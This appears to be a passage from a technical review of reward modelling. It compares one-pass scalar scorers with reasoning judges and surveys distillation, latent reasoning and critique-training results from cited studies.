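A long sum is a poor example of a serial problem, because TC⁰ circuits can add any number of numbers without running totals. Running totals do make the sum easy to check line by line. In practice, a model may still fail at long sums because it has not learned the parallel method in training.

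The theorems do not establish how many of the items a reward model sees are of the hard kind. Merrill and Sabharwal's results are about worst cases, so a single pass might fail on a few unusual inputs and succeed on nearly all the rest. He et al. distinguish tasks like this from tasks where every one-pass model fails on a fixed share of inputs, and from tasks where it can only guess. Nobody has sorted real judging tasks in this way. The items most likely to be hard are bare answers to multi-step problems and some code. A program does not show its own execution, so a scorer may have to trace a loop through many rounds to find out what the program prints.

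A developer can make some of these items easier to score by having the policy write out its working and giving that to the scorer. This requires no extra forward passes at judging time, although the scorer has more text to process.

### What models solve without writing

Measuring what current models can do without reasoning in text gives a better idea of the practical limit. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, showed 13 models ten solved examples and then asked them to answer a question immediately. The questions were either nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, in which each operation may need the result of another, or multiplication of two four-digit numbers. They also tested whether inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer helped. This filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information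 about the answer.

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
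| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

A model can compute the many small products in a multiplication in parallel, while nested arithmetic is more sequential. Several models do much worse on nested arithmetic. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, is almost always right on multiplication and usually wrong on nested arithmetic. But GPT-5.5 gets nearly everything right on both, so five to seven dependent operations can fit in one pass. The tank problem takes fewer steps than that, so a direct scorer built on a strong enough model might well solve it without writing anything.

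Filler is relevant to direct scorers because a model can read it in parallel with the rest of the prompt, so a developer could append it to every input and still get a verdict in one forward pass. In theory, filler allows more computation in each layer but adds no layers, so it should help only with problems that a model can solve in parallel. In the table, it helps some models by about 10 points and others not at all. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is less reliable than the rest. The researchers could not insert the filler themselves for that model or for the GPT models, which may have affected which responses they compared.

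It is also unclear what the filler does. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler still raised accuracy when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from reading the question, so the gain can't have come from computing the answer at those tokens. Training the same model to use filler better, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, produced no benefit that lasted at test time. There is no known method that reward model developers could adopt.

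Recalling facts in sequence is another form of unwritten reasoning. To check a claim about where a novel's author was born, a model has to recall the author and then the birthplace. In a single pass, the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first. Baherwani and colleagues cite Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) as showing that frontier models can do this without writing the intermediate fact. A judge that checks factual claims would often need such chains of recall, but they tend to be much shorter than a calculation.

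Results on competition mathematics are less favourable. He and colleagues had four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reason about problems from MATH-500, then replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model kept the most accuracy, but the number of problems that depended on the reasoning was about the same at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 82 percentage points on the harder problems of AIME 2024.

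These figures probably understate what a direct scorer could do. The models had learned to rely on written reasoning, and the researchers did not train them to answer without it. The models also had to find the solutions themselves, whereas a reward model often has a worked solution to check.

### Removing the steps during training

A developer can also start with a model that writes its reasoning steps and train it to answer without writing them. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Deng, Prasad and colleagues trained a small network to predict a teacher model's hidden states as it writes its reasoning. A student model then answers from these predicted states, so the reasoning happens across the model's layers instead of in written steps.

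*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), by Deng, Choi and Shieber, later introduced a simpler method. In the paper's example, 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. It is then fine-tuned in stages on examples with fewer and fewer of the partial-product tokens, until the answer directly follows the question. Because the final model answers in one pass, this is the closest parallel in mathematics to internalising a judge's rationale.

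Baherwani and colleagues report that the stepwise method scored over 50% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In 2021, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 5.2% on these problems when fine-tuned to answer without steps and 20.6% when it wrote them, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. The two results come from different models, so the method accounts for only part of the improvement. Neither success contradicts the theory, because GSM8K problems take only a few steps and multiplication is in TC⁰.

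Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, tested how far such training can shorten the text without removing it. A frozen teacher reads a problem $x$ and its own full reasoning $r$, and assigns probabilities to the answer $y$. The student is a copy of the teacher that sees only the beginning of the reasoning, $\bar r$, cut off at a random point. Training minimises the difference between their answers:

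$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, r)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, \bar r)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If $\bar r$ were always empty, this would be ordinary distillation into a direct answer. The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when the researchers stopped its reasoning after a given number of tokens.

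| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K, before training | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 19.0 | 23.6 |
| 128 | 26.3 | 63.5 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| 256 | 54.7 | 86.3 | 26.0 | 35.2 |
| 512 | 83.2 | 92.1 | 45.4 | 58.0 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |

After training, the model still needed some text on the easier problems, but far less than before. With 32 tokens it gained only about 4 points on either set. So short a text may leave out steps that the model cannot make up for in one forward pass, or the model may have had too little practice with such short texts because the random cuts rarely produced them. The model did gain 15.5 points at 32 tokens on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A reward model that writes a rationale of one or two hundred tokens might therefore keep much of the benefit of a long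 one with a fraction of the compute, although it would no longer be a direct scorer.

### Steps computed but not written

Latent reasoning works through a sequence of steps without writing them out. Coconut and CODI do this by feeding the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with these hidden states, while CODI trains the model to match its own written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues' latent judge is another method of this kind. Training can be unstable, but *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that supervising each latent step makes it more stable.

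Each continuous thought needs its own forward pass, so the method can add serial computation, but it escapes the ceiling only if the number of thoughts grows with the length of the problem. A vector can hold much more information than a token (He and colleagues), but longer problems still need more steps. Zhu and colleagues also found a practical limit. Their model worked well when each latent token stored one intermediate result. When they merged neighbouring results, so that the model had to do up to three times as much work between tokens, its accuracy on larger numbers fell almost to zero.

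It is hard to tell whether a model uses its continuous thoughts at all. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that a linear map could turn the thought vectors into the hidden states of a model that writes the same steps. They conclude that the vectors are compressed reasoning steps that influence the answer. Small changes to an early vector, aimed at a particular answer, altered the model's output in 22% to 24% of cases. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, which suggests that the model could usually reach its answer from the question alone.

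Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared Coconut and CODI with a control that used a fixed set of learned tokens in place of continuous thoughts. The control matched Coconut in training schedule and number of extra positions, but its thoughts did not build on one another. All the models started from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The researchers then removed the thoughts at test time.

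| Model | Following links in a graph | Same, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Same, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Written steps | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |

On the graph task, the thoughts made no difference. Earlier researchers had seen signs in Coconut's vectors that it explored several paths at once, but Aswal and colleagues found the same signs in the control. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts made Coconut and CODI much worse, but a variant of Coconut with a less regular training schedule scored 39.1 without its thoughts and 30.8 with them. Evidently a model can learn to rely on its thoughts, ignore them or even do worse with them, depending on the task and the training. A latent judge needs the same test, because higher accuracy after training doesn't show that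 its latent steps produce the verdicts.

Another option is a looped model, which runs the same block of layers several times before answering. This makes the network deeper without adding weights. Huginn-3.5B repeats its block 32 times by default. Because all the tokens go through each repetition in parallel, this takes much less time than writing a token per step. A model with a fixed number of loops is still subject to the ceiling, but it may not need many. If each loop could combine pairs of swaps, seven loops would be enough for 128 swaps.

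In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a small classifier to predict from Huginn's hidden states whether the model's answer would be correct. The chance that the classifier rated a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one was close to 100% for simple arithmetic problems and about 80% for short Python programs. Predictions improved over Huginn's first few loops and then levelled off. The classifier is a kind of reward model that needs no text, but it judges only Huginn's own answers, whereas a general reward model has to judge another model's work from the text alone.

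### Critics that reason

Researchers have also applied the argument about depth to critics in reinforcement learning. A critic reads an unfinished response and estimates how likely the policy is to complete it correctly, which helps the training algorithm assign credit to parts of the response. Critics usually produce this estimate in one forward pass, through a scalar head. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

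Their theoretical argument concerns representation complexity, which is how hard a function is to express rather than to learn. Earlier work showed how to turn any problem solvable in polynomial time into a task where estimating the chance of success is as hard as the original problem. A one-pass critic can compute only functions in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as most theorists believe, then a one-pass critic cannot estimate the chance of success in some of these tasks, and adding parameters without adding steps will not help.

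In one experiment, one-pass critics and reasoning critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained to predict a fixed policy's success on mathematics problems. The one-pass critics made similar errors at every size, and their accuracy varied greatly between training runs. The reasoning critics were more accurate at each size and improved as size increased.

| Test | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
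|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 2 continuations | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picking the best of 8 continuations | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Squared error, problems like the training data | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, MATH-500 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, science questions (GPQA) | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The reasoning critic's advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 51.9 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the reasoning critic and 50.4 when trained with the one-pass critic. Each training step with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard training with a one-pass critic.

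The theory explains less of this result than it might seem to. As Shan and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes reasoning whose length can grow with the problem, while their critic has a limited number of tokens. It also doesn't predict whether a 14-billion-parameter critic should beat a 0.6-billion-parameter one on problems of ordinary length. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the reasoning critic's prompt included the policy's size and recent success rate. Without this information, its error on familiar problems rose from 0.051 to 0.058, an increase equal to about half its lead over the one-pass critic.

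A critic also has a harder task than a reward model, because it has to predict what a particular policy will do next. Even GPT-5 did this poorly when given only a prompt. A reward model gets the finished response, often with its working, and only has to score it. The flat results for one-pass critics are therefore weak evidence that direct scorers will stop improving as they grow.

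## Training a direct scorer on a reasoning judge's verdicts

A direct scorer can compute many of a reasoning judge's verdicts in a single forward pass, though probably not all of them. To teach it those verdicts, a developer runs the judge (the teacher) on a large set of responses and records some part of its output. The developer then trains the scorer (the student) on that record, so the choice of what to record limits what the student can learn.

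### Labels, margins, distributions and rationales

The simplest record of a verdict is a hard label, which names the response the judge preferred. The student trains on it with the Bradley–Terry loss, as it would on a human preference. This works with any judge, including a commercial model that returns only text, but each pair of responses provides only one bit of information.

A margin carries more information. If the judge gives one response 8 out of 10 and the other 3, the student can learn the difference of 5 as well as the order. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, train a scalar head this way by minimising

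$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \big((r_w - r_l) - (s_w - s_l)\big)^2$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the student's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the teacher's. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing two scores apart however far apart they already are. The margin loss also penalises a gap that is too wide, so the student has to learn the difference between a slightly worse response and a badly wrong one.

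A full distribution gives the judge's probability for every possible score. A judge that gives 3 and 5 a 50% probability each has the same expected score as one that is certain of 4, but their distributions differ. To train on the full distribution, the developer needs the judge's token probabilities and a direct scorer that outputs probabilities over the same scores.

The student can also train on the judge's rationales. It keeps the layer that produces words and learns to write the rationales as well as score responses. Both tasks adjust the layers beneath, so the rationales can change how the model represents a response. The developer drops the writing task after training, so the verdict requires no extra tokens.

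### The best student is the judge's average

A judge that samples its rationales does not have one distribution to copy. It writes a rationale $z$ for the response $x$ with probability $\pi(z \mid x)$ and then gives score $s$ the probability $q(s \mid x, z)$. The student sees only $x$ and outputs $p(s \mid x)$. Training minimises the KL divergence between them, averaged over the rationales:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_s q(s \mid x,z)\log q(s \mid x,z) - \sum_s q(s \mid x,z)\log p(s \mid x)\Big]$$

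Only the second sum involves the student. Averaging it over the rationales gives $-\sum_s \bar q(s \mid x) \log p(s \mid x)$, where

$$\bar q(s \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, q(s \mid x, z)$$

is the judge's average distribution. This expression is smallest when $p = \bar q$, so the best possible student outputs the average of the judge's distributions over all the rationales it might write. The loss splits accordingly:

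$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, \bar q)\big]$$

Here $q_z$ is the judge's distribution after rationale $z$. The last term remains even for a perfect student. It measures how much the judge's score depends on which rationale it writes, and it is zero if $q_z$ is the same for every $z$.

Suppose a pointwise judge rates the answer "750 hours" in the tank example on a scale from 1 to 5. It identifies the wrong unit in half of its rationales and checks only the arithmetic in the other half.

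| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge notices the unit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Judge checks only the arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| Average, the student's target | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.95 |

A competing response gives the correct "750 minutes" with untidy working, and the judge scores it 4.0 every time. The judge scores the wrong answer higher in half of its runs. A student that has learned the judge's average score gives the wrong answer 2.95 and always ranks the pair correctly, so it is more reliable on this pair than a single run of the judge.

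The student would still rank this pair correctly if only a quarter of the judge's rationales identified the unit error. The wrong answer scores 2.9 points below its competitor when a rationale identifies the error and 0.8 points above when it doesn't, so the break-even rate is 0.8/3.7, or about 22%. Below that rate, the student always ranks the pair incorrectly, while a single run of the judge is still occasionally right.

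The judge could get the same benefit by averaging over several rationales, so outperforming a single run does not make the student better than the judge. Averaging also restores some of the spread in the verdict distribution that writing a rationale removes. In the table, each of the judge's distributions puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, but the averaged target does not.

Hard labels can lead to the same result. If the developer samples one score from the judge for each rationale, those scores still average to $\bar q$. But a sampled score is a noisier target than a distribution, so the student needs more examples to reach the average.

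The derivation assumes that the student can compute the right average for each response. If it can't distinguish "750 hours" from "750 minutes" in one pass, training pulls both scores towards the average of the two targets, about 3.5. The student then learns how often the judge finds errors in similar answers, but not how to detect the error in a particular answer.

### A 9B student of a 27B judge

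The clearest demonstration so far comes from image generation, where Jin and colleagues' Z-Reward trains models to rate images on realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well they match the prompt. Human annotators score each quality from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, using a guide with 15 to 20 example images for each of the five main levels. They also compare images made from the same prompt before settling on a score. The guide's images alone would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many to put in a reward model's prompt, so the model has to learn the standard from the scores.

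The teacher is Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. For two images made from the same prompt, it writes a group of rationales about each and produces a distribution over scores after every one. Part of its reward depends on the expected score $\mu$ and the human score $\hat s$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat s|}{4}$$

Another part compares the gap between the two images' expected scores with the gap between their human scores. If annotators gave the images 4 and 3 and the teacher's expected scores are 3.6 and 3.2, the better image's rationale receives 0.9 for its score. The gap between the expected scores is 0.4 instead of 1, which is worth 0.85.

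Jin and colleagues combine this reinforcement learning with two supervised losses. One raises the probability of the human score after each rationale, and the other corrects the gap between the two images' scores. They chose to match the gap because a Bradley–Terry loss can keep widening it even when both scores should stay near the human ratings.

The student, Qwen3.5-9B, has a third as many parameters as the teacher. The frozen teacher writes a rationale for an image and gives a score distribution. The student receives only the prompt, the image and the name of the quality being scored, and learns to match that distribution by minimising the KL divergence analysed above. It gives an expected score after one output token, while the judges that reason write about 750 tokens.

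The next table shows how often each model ranks two images from the same prompt in the same order as the annotators. Clear pairs are those whose human scores differ by more than half a point.

| Model | Writes a rationale first? | All pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, fine-tuned on human scores | No | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| 9B, RewardDance | No | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 9B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 77.0 | 90.8 |
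| 9B, trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| 9B, reasoning corrected by the teacher | Yes | 83.1 | 96.4 |
| 9B, distilled student | No | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| 27B, no fine-tuning | No | 74.4 | 95.4 |
| 27B, fine-tuned on human scores | No | 81.4 | 96.4 |
| 27B, RewardDance | No | 84.3 | 97.1 |
| 27B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| 27B, teacher | Yes | 89.6 | 98.9 |

RewardDance is an earlier method that scores without reasoning first. The version tested here was also trained on after-the-fact explanations from a larger model, Qwen-3.6-Max.

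The student's gain over the fine-tuned 9B model was 94% of its teacher's gain and about 150% of the gain of the 9B judge trained in the same way as the teacher. The student probably outperformed the 9B judge because its 27B teacher had knowledge that the 9B judge lacked.

The 9B model whose reasoning the teacher corrected wrote its own rationales, and the 27B teacher's probabilities for each token showed which tokens to make more or less likely. It still finished 5.5 points behind the student that wrote no rationale. Jin and colleagues suggest that a 9B model seldom writes strong rationales, so the teacher could only improve on weak ones. They did not train a 9B model to write a rationale and then match the teacher's score distribution, so the result cannot show that writing rationales is useless to a model of this size.

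### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

The student may beat the fine-tuned 9B baseline because the teacher's score distributions are easier to learn from than human scores. A training image usually has only one human score, which reflects one annotator's quirks, whereas a distribution also shows which neighbouring scores are plausible. More accurate labels cannot explain the lead, because the baseline trained on human scores and human scores are the right answers in the test.

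The experiment did not include a 9B student distilled from a non-reasoning 27B teacher, but the table gives some idea of how one would have done. The reasoning judge's student beats the two 27B models fine-tuned to score without reasoning by 7.2 and 4.4 points, so a student of either model would have had to beat its own teacher by that much to match the reasoning judge's student.

The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker on clear pairs. The 27B model gets 95.4% of them right with no fine-tuning and no rationale, and 96.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. A teacher that never reasoned could therefore have produced most of the student's improvement from 84.0% to 98.0%. If the rationales added anything that a large direct scorer lacks, they did so mainly on pairs that the annotators scored almost equally.

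Even there, the rationales may explain only part of the teacher's advantage over the 27B direct scorers, because the teacher was also better trained. Adding the supervised losses to reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3.5 points at 27B and by 6.9 points at 9B. Jin and colleagues did not train a direct scorer with the same two losses, so nobody knows how much of the gap those losses would close without reasoning.

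The supervised losses may also make the teacher's score depend less on its rationale. They apply after every rationale the teacher writes, including mistaken ones, so the teacher can learn to give the human score regardless of what it wrote. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the score sometimes depends more on this supervision than on the rationale, although they say this happens in a minority of cases. In those cases, the student is in effect learning from a direct judgement, even though the teacher wrote a rationale first.

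Jin and colleagues' annotators scored the test set with the same guide they used for the training data, so the 94% applies to familiar material. Judging an image also seems to need few steps that depend on earlier ones, because a model can look for a sixth finger, a missing object and a misplaced shadow in parallel. The result is therefore weak evidence about mathematics and code, where direct verdicts on text lag furthest behind reasoned ones.

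### Which kinds of reasoning transferred to direct answers

The idea of training a model on its own reasoned answers is older. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) takes its name from psychology, where System 1 is quick, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. It used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The model first answered questions with a method that generates intermediate text. The researchers kept only the answers that were consistent across repeated runs or reordered inputs, discarded the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the model to give those answers immediately.

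For judging, the slow method was Branch-Solve-Merge, in which the model lists criteria suited to the request, evaluates the responses on each one separately, and combines the results. The researchers ran it on 19,672 pairs of responses from OASST2, a collection of conversations with assistants, and kept only the pairs where the same response won regardless of which was shown first. The student's output was four tokens long, enough for a formatted verdict, while the judge wrote about 2,100 tokens.

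The other tasks were joining the last letters of words, tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, answering trivia questions that come with a misleading opinion, and solving GSM8K's school math problems. The table gives agreement with people for the two judging tasks and accuracy for the rest. Some students were trained on the model's own direct answers, the control missing from Z-Reward.

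| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Student of direct answers | Student of reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0 | 44.5 | 69.5 | 98.0 |
| Coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 54.5 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | – | 81.3 |
| Judging, OASST2 | 32.0 | 49.1 | – | 58.4 |
| Judging, MT-bench | 28.1 | 64.5 | – | 72.4 |
| School mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | – | 7.1 |

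Judging transferred well to the student, which agreed with people more often than the slow judge did on both test sets. The student's verdict changed with the order of the responses on 12% of OASST2 pairs, compared with 30% for the slow judge and 57% for the untrained direct judge. The filter probably accounts for part of this, because it removed the pairs on which the slow judge gave inconsistent verdicts. On the last-letter task, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 87.5% without the filter.

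The untrained direct judge was a very weak baseline. On MT-bench, a set of questions in eight categories, swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict 81% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning might have fixed much of that, so a better comparison is with a student trained on the model's direct verdicts, which the breakdown by category includes. Averaged over the eight categories, that student agreed with people 61% of the time, the reasoning judge 66%, and the student trained on the reasoning judge's verdicts 72%. The student trained on reasoned verdicts also led in every category. This is good evidence that training a text judge on reasoned verdicts can work better than training it on direct ones, although the model dates from 2023 and was poor at judging to begin with.

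The complete failure on school mathematics fits the argument about serial steps, because each step in a mathematics problem often depends on the result of an earlier one. Branch-Solve-Merge, by contrast, evaluates each criterion independently, so a model can do much of the work in parallel. Similarly, the last letters are independent of one another, and the coin's final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd.

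Depth probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Deng, Choi and Shieber got far better results on the same problems, with a different model, by gradually removing the written steps. The students here were trained on only 7,461 final answers, about 57% of them correct, without the steps leading to them. Distilling only verdicts might likewise fail to teach a check that the student could learn if the training also included the check's intermediate results.

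Training a model on a reasoning judge's verdicts made it better at judging math answers, although the same technique had not improved its ability to solve problems. In the mathematics category of MT-bench, the model trained on verdicts reached through reasoning agreed with people 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained on verdicts given without reasoning.

### Richer targets from a teacher that doesn't reason

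RM-Distiller separates the value of a richer record from the value of reasoning, because its teachers mostly score without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B as teachers, turned off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode, and prompted both models to give scores without explanations. They trained the student, a scalar reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,000 prompts.

Zhou and colleagues started with a student trained on hard labels and added three changes one at a time. First, they replaced the labels with margins. Second, they had the teacher correct rejected responses with as few edits as possible, so that the two responses in a pair differ mainly in quality. In their example, a response recommends `L[0]` for the last element of a Python list, and the teacher changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. Third, they kept the student's word-producing layer during training and trained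 the student to write the teacher's answers to the prompts as an extra task.

| Student of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| With margins | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| With edited pairs | 78.7 | 61.5 |
| With answer-writing | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| The teacher itself | 83.9 | 69.1 |

The three additions closed 69% of the gap between the hard-label student and its teacher on RewardBench and 48% on RM-Bench, even though there was no reasoning to transfer. A distillation study that compares training on a reasoning judge's score distributions with training on hard labels would therefore credit reasoning with gains that any teacher's scores can produce.

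Starting from human-labelled pairs, the 3B student reached an average of 84.5 on RewardBench, slightly above its teacher. But it was still easier to mislead with style, scoring 40.5 on the hard part of RM-Bench while the teacher scored 52.1.

One part of the method does involve reasoning. Before editing a rejected response, the teacher writes a diagnosis of what is wrong with the response and how to improve it. It then scores the edited version with the diagnosis and the original's score as context. Zhou and colleagues compared students trained on these scores with students trained on scores that Qwen3-14B gave without either. With both, the average rose from 75.8 to 78.7 on RewardBench and from 60.7 to 61.5 on RM-Bench.

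This is the closest RM-Distiller comes to testing whether a teacher's written analysis helps a scalar student, but the original score may have helped as much as the diagnosis. Without that score, the teacher often gave two similar responses the same or nearly the same score. The gains also don't look like the ones reasoning usually brings. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on the subtle comparisons of Chat Hard and by 4.8 points in safety, but fell by 3.5 points in mathematics and code.

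### Critiques as a second training task

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, tested whether a scorer can benefit from learning to write critiques that it never writes in use. Their model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, rates edited images against the original image and the editing instruction. It has a scoring head and a word-producing layer on top of shared layers, and training minimises

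$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where the first loss teaches it to rank images as people do and the second to write critiques. GPT-5 wrote the critiques for 200,000 examples, explaining a score that it had already been given. The best results on EditReward-Bench came with $\alpha = 0.7$, so the text had more weight than the ranking. In use, the model runs only the scoring head.

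The controls are better than in most work on this question because all of the models below trained on the same images and preferences, and only the text changed.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques shuffled between examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
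| Critiques written to explain the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Captions that described the images and the edit without judging them produced about half of the improvement. That half seems to come from learning to notice what is in the images and what has changed. The other half depends on evaluation, and most of it remained when GPT-5 could not see the score it was supposed to justify. The shuffled critiques are a less useful control than they seem, because trying to predict text about a different image can damage the shared layers. Their poor result therefore doesn't show how harmless but irrelevant text would affect the score.

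GPT-5 scored 75.5% as a judge on this benchmark, below the 79.2% of the baseline with no text. The critiques must therefore have helped by drawing the student's training towards relevant features of the images, not by giving it better verdicts to copy. Yang and colleagues did not train a judge of the same size, on the same data, to write a critique before scoring, so their results don't show how much of the gap to such a judge the student closed.

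A similar caution seems to apply to text. In RM-Distiller, the answer-writing task raised the students' RewardBench scores by 1.5 and 2.7 points, although the answers contain no evaluation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the student retaining more of its knowledge of language, which training on scores alone can erode. A text scorer that improves after learning to write critiques therefore needs to be compared with one that learned to write ordinary answers.

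Most text-based work on critiques still uses them at scoring time, so it is hard to tell how much the training alone contributed. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B critique responses and score each one. They kept only the preference pairs on which its average scores agreed with the human label, and refined the critiques by summarising or ranking them. The model learned first to write these critiques and then to score responses with the critique in view. It reached 89.6 or 90.5 on RewardBench, depending on the refinement method, compared with 86.4 for a plain scalar head trained on the same preferences.

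The model wrote the critiques itself, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger teacher's knowledge. Most of the improvement was in safety, where accuracy rose by more than 10 points, while mathematics and code gained 0.9 or 2.6 points. Since safety verdicts seem to depend largely on knowing the rules, a direct scorer might keep much of this improvement if it learned from the critiques without writing any. Yu and colleagues did not train such a model.

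A small model can score responses less accurately when it writes a critique first. Zhou and colleagues trained their 3B student to critique a response before scoring it, following the method of Ankner, Paul and colleagues. It scored 68.1 on RewardBench, below the 71.8 of the student trained on hard labels to score directly. A version that read critiques written by Qwen3-14B scored 78.0. The scoring head benefited from good critiques, but the small model evidently could not write them itself, and relying on the larger model's critiques brings back the computation needed to generate them.

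### The experiment still missing on text

Jin and colleagues expect their method to work for language-model responses but leave this for future work, and no replication on text seems to have appeared yet. The related latent-variable method of Lee and colleagues treats the reasoning as a hidden variable between the response and the score, much as the average $\bar q$ does, but its scalar head still needs a written trace as input.

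Wu and colleagues' model would suit the experiment because it can judge with a rationale (slow mode) or without one (fast mode). A developer could sample several rationales for each training pair in slow mode, average the verdicts, and train the fast mode on those averages. For comparison, a second copy would train on averaged fast-mode verdicts for the same pairs. The most informative items would be those that only the slow mode gets right.

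The experiment would not take much compute. The developer would need to generate eight rationales of 750 tokens for each of 20,000 pairs, or 120 million tokens in total, only once. A pointwise judge that reasons would generate about three billion tokens in every 1,000-step run of reinforcement learning.

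## Unfamiliar tasks, new criteria and the effect of more preference data

A direct scorer that agrees with a reasoning judge on a test set may have learned either to judge responses or just to recognize the kinds that tend to win in its training data. Both would produce the same scores on familiar material, but the scores would differ when the prompts and responses change, or when the developer changes the standard for a good response.

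### One base model on familiar and unfamiliar data

The most useful comparison comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments with LatentRM, in which they train a critique to make a scalar head more accurate. LatentRM writes a rationale of up to 8,192 tokens, so it is not a direct scorer. The rationale is "latent" in the statistical sense that the training data do not include it. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary scalar reward model and a generative judge. All three models started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained once on the same 43,201 examples, which covered general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to mislead a judge.

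Lee and colleagues had already removed the 40% of examples that small networks could predict best from surface statistics of the text. The familiar test set came from the same filtered pool, so the simplest shortcuts should have helped less there than in ordinary preference data.

Many of the examples have more than two responses, so accuracy on the familiar test set is measured by Kendall's tau. If a ranking puts $C$ pairs of responses in the correct order and $D$ in the wrong order, and there are no ties, then

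$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 0.673 means that about 84% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.588 means about 79%. The other rows of the table give accuracy on pairs.

| Test | Scalar scorer | Judge before training | Judge after training | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data (tau) | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.588 | 0.712 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 75.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
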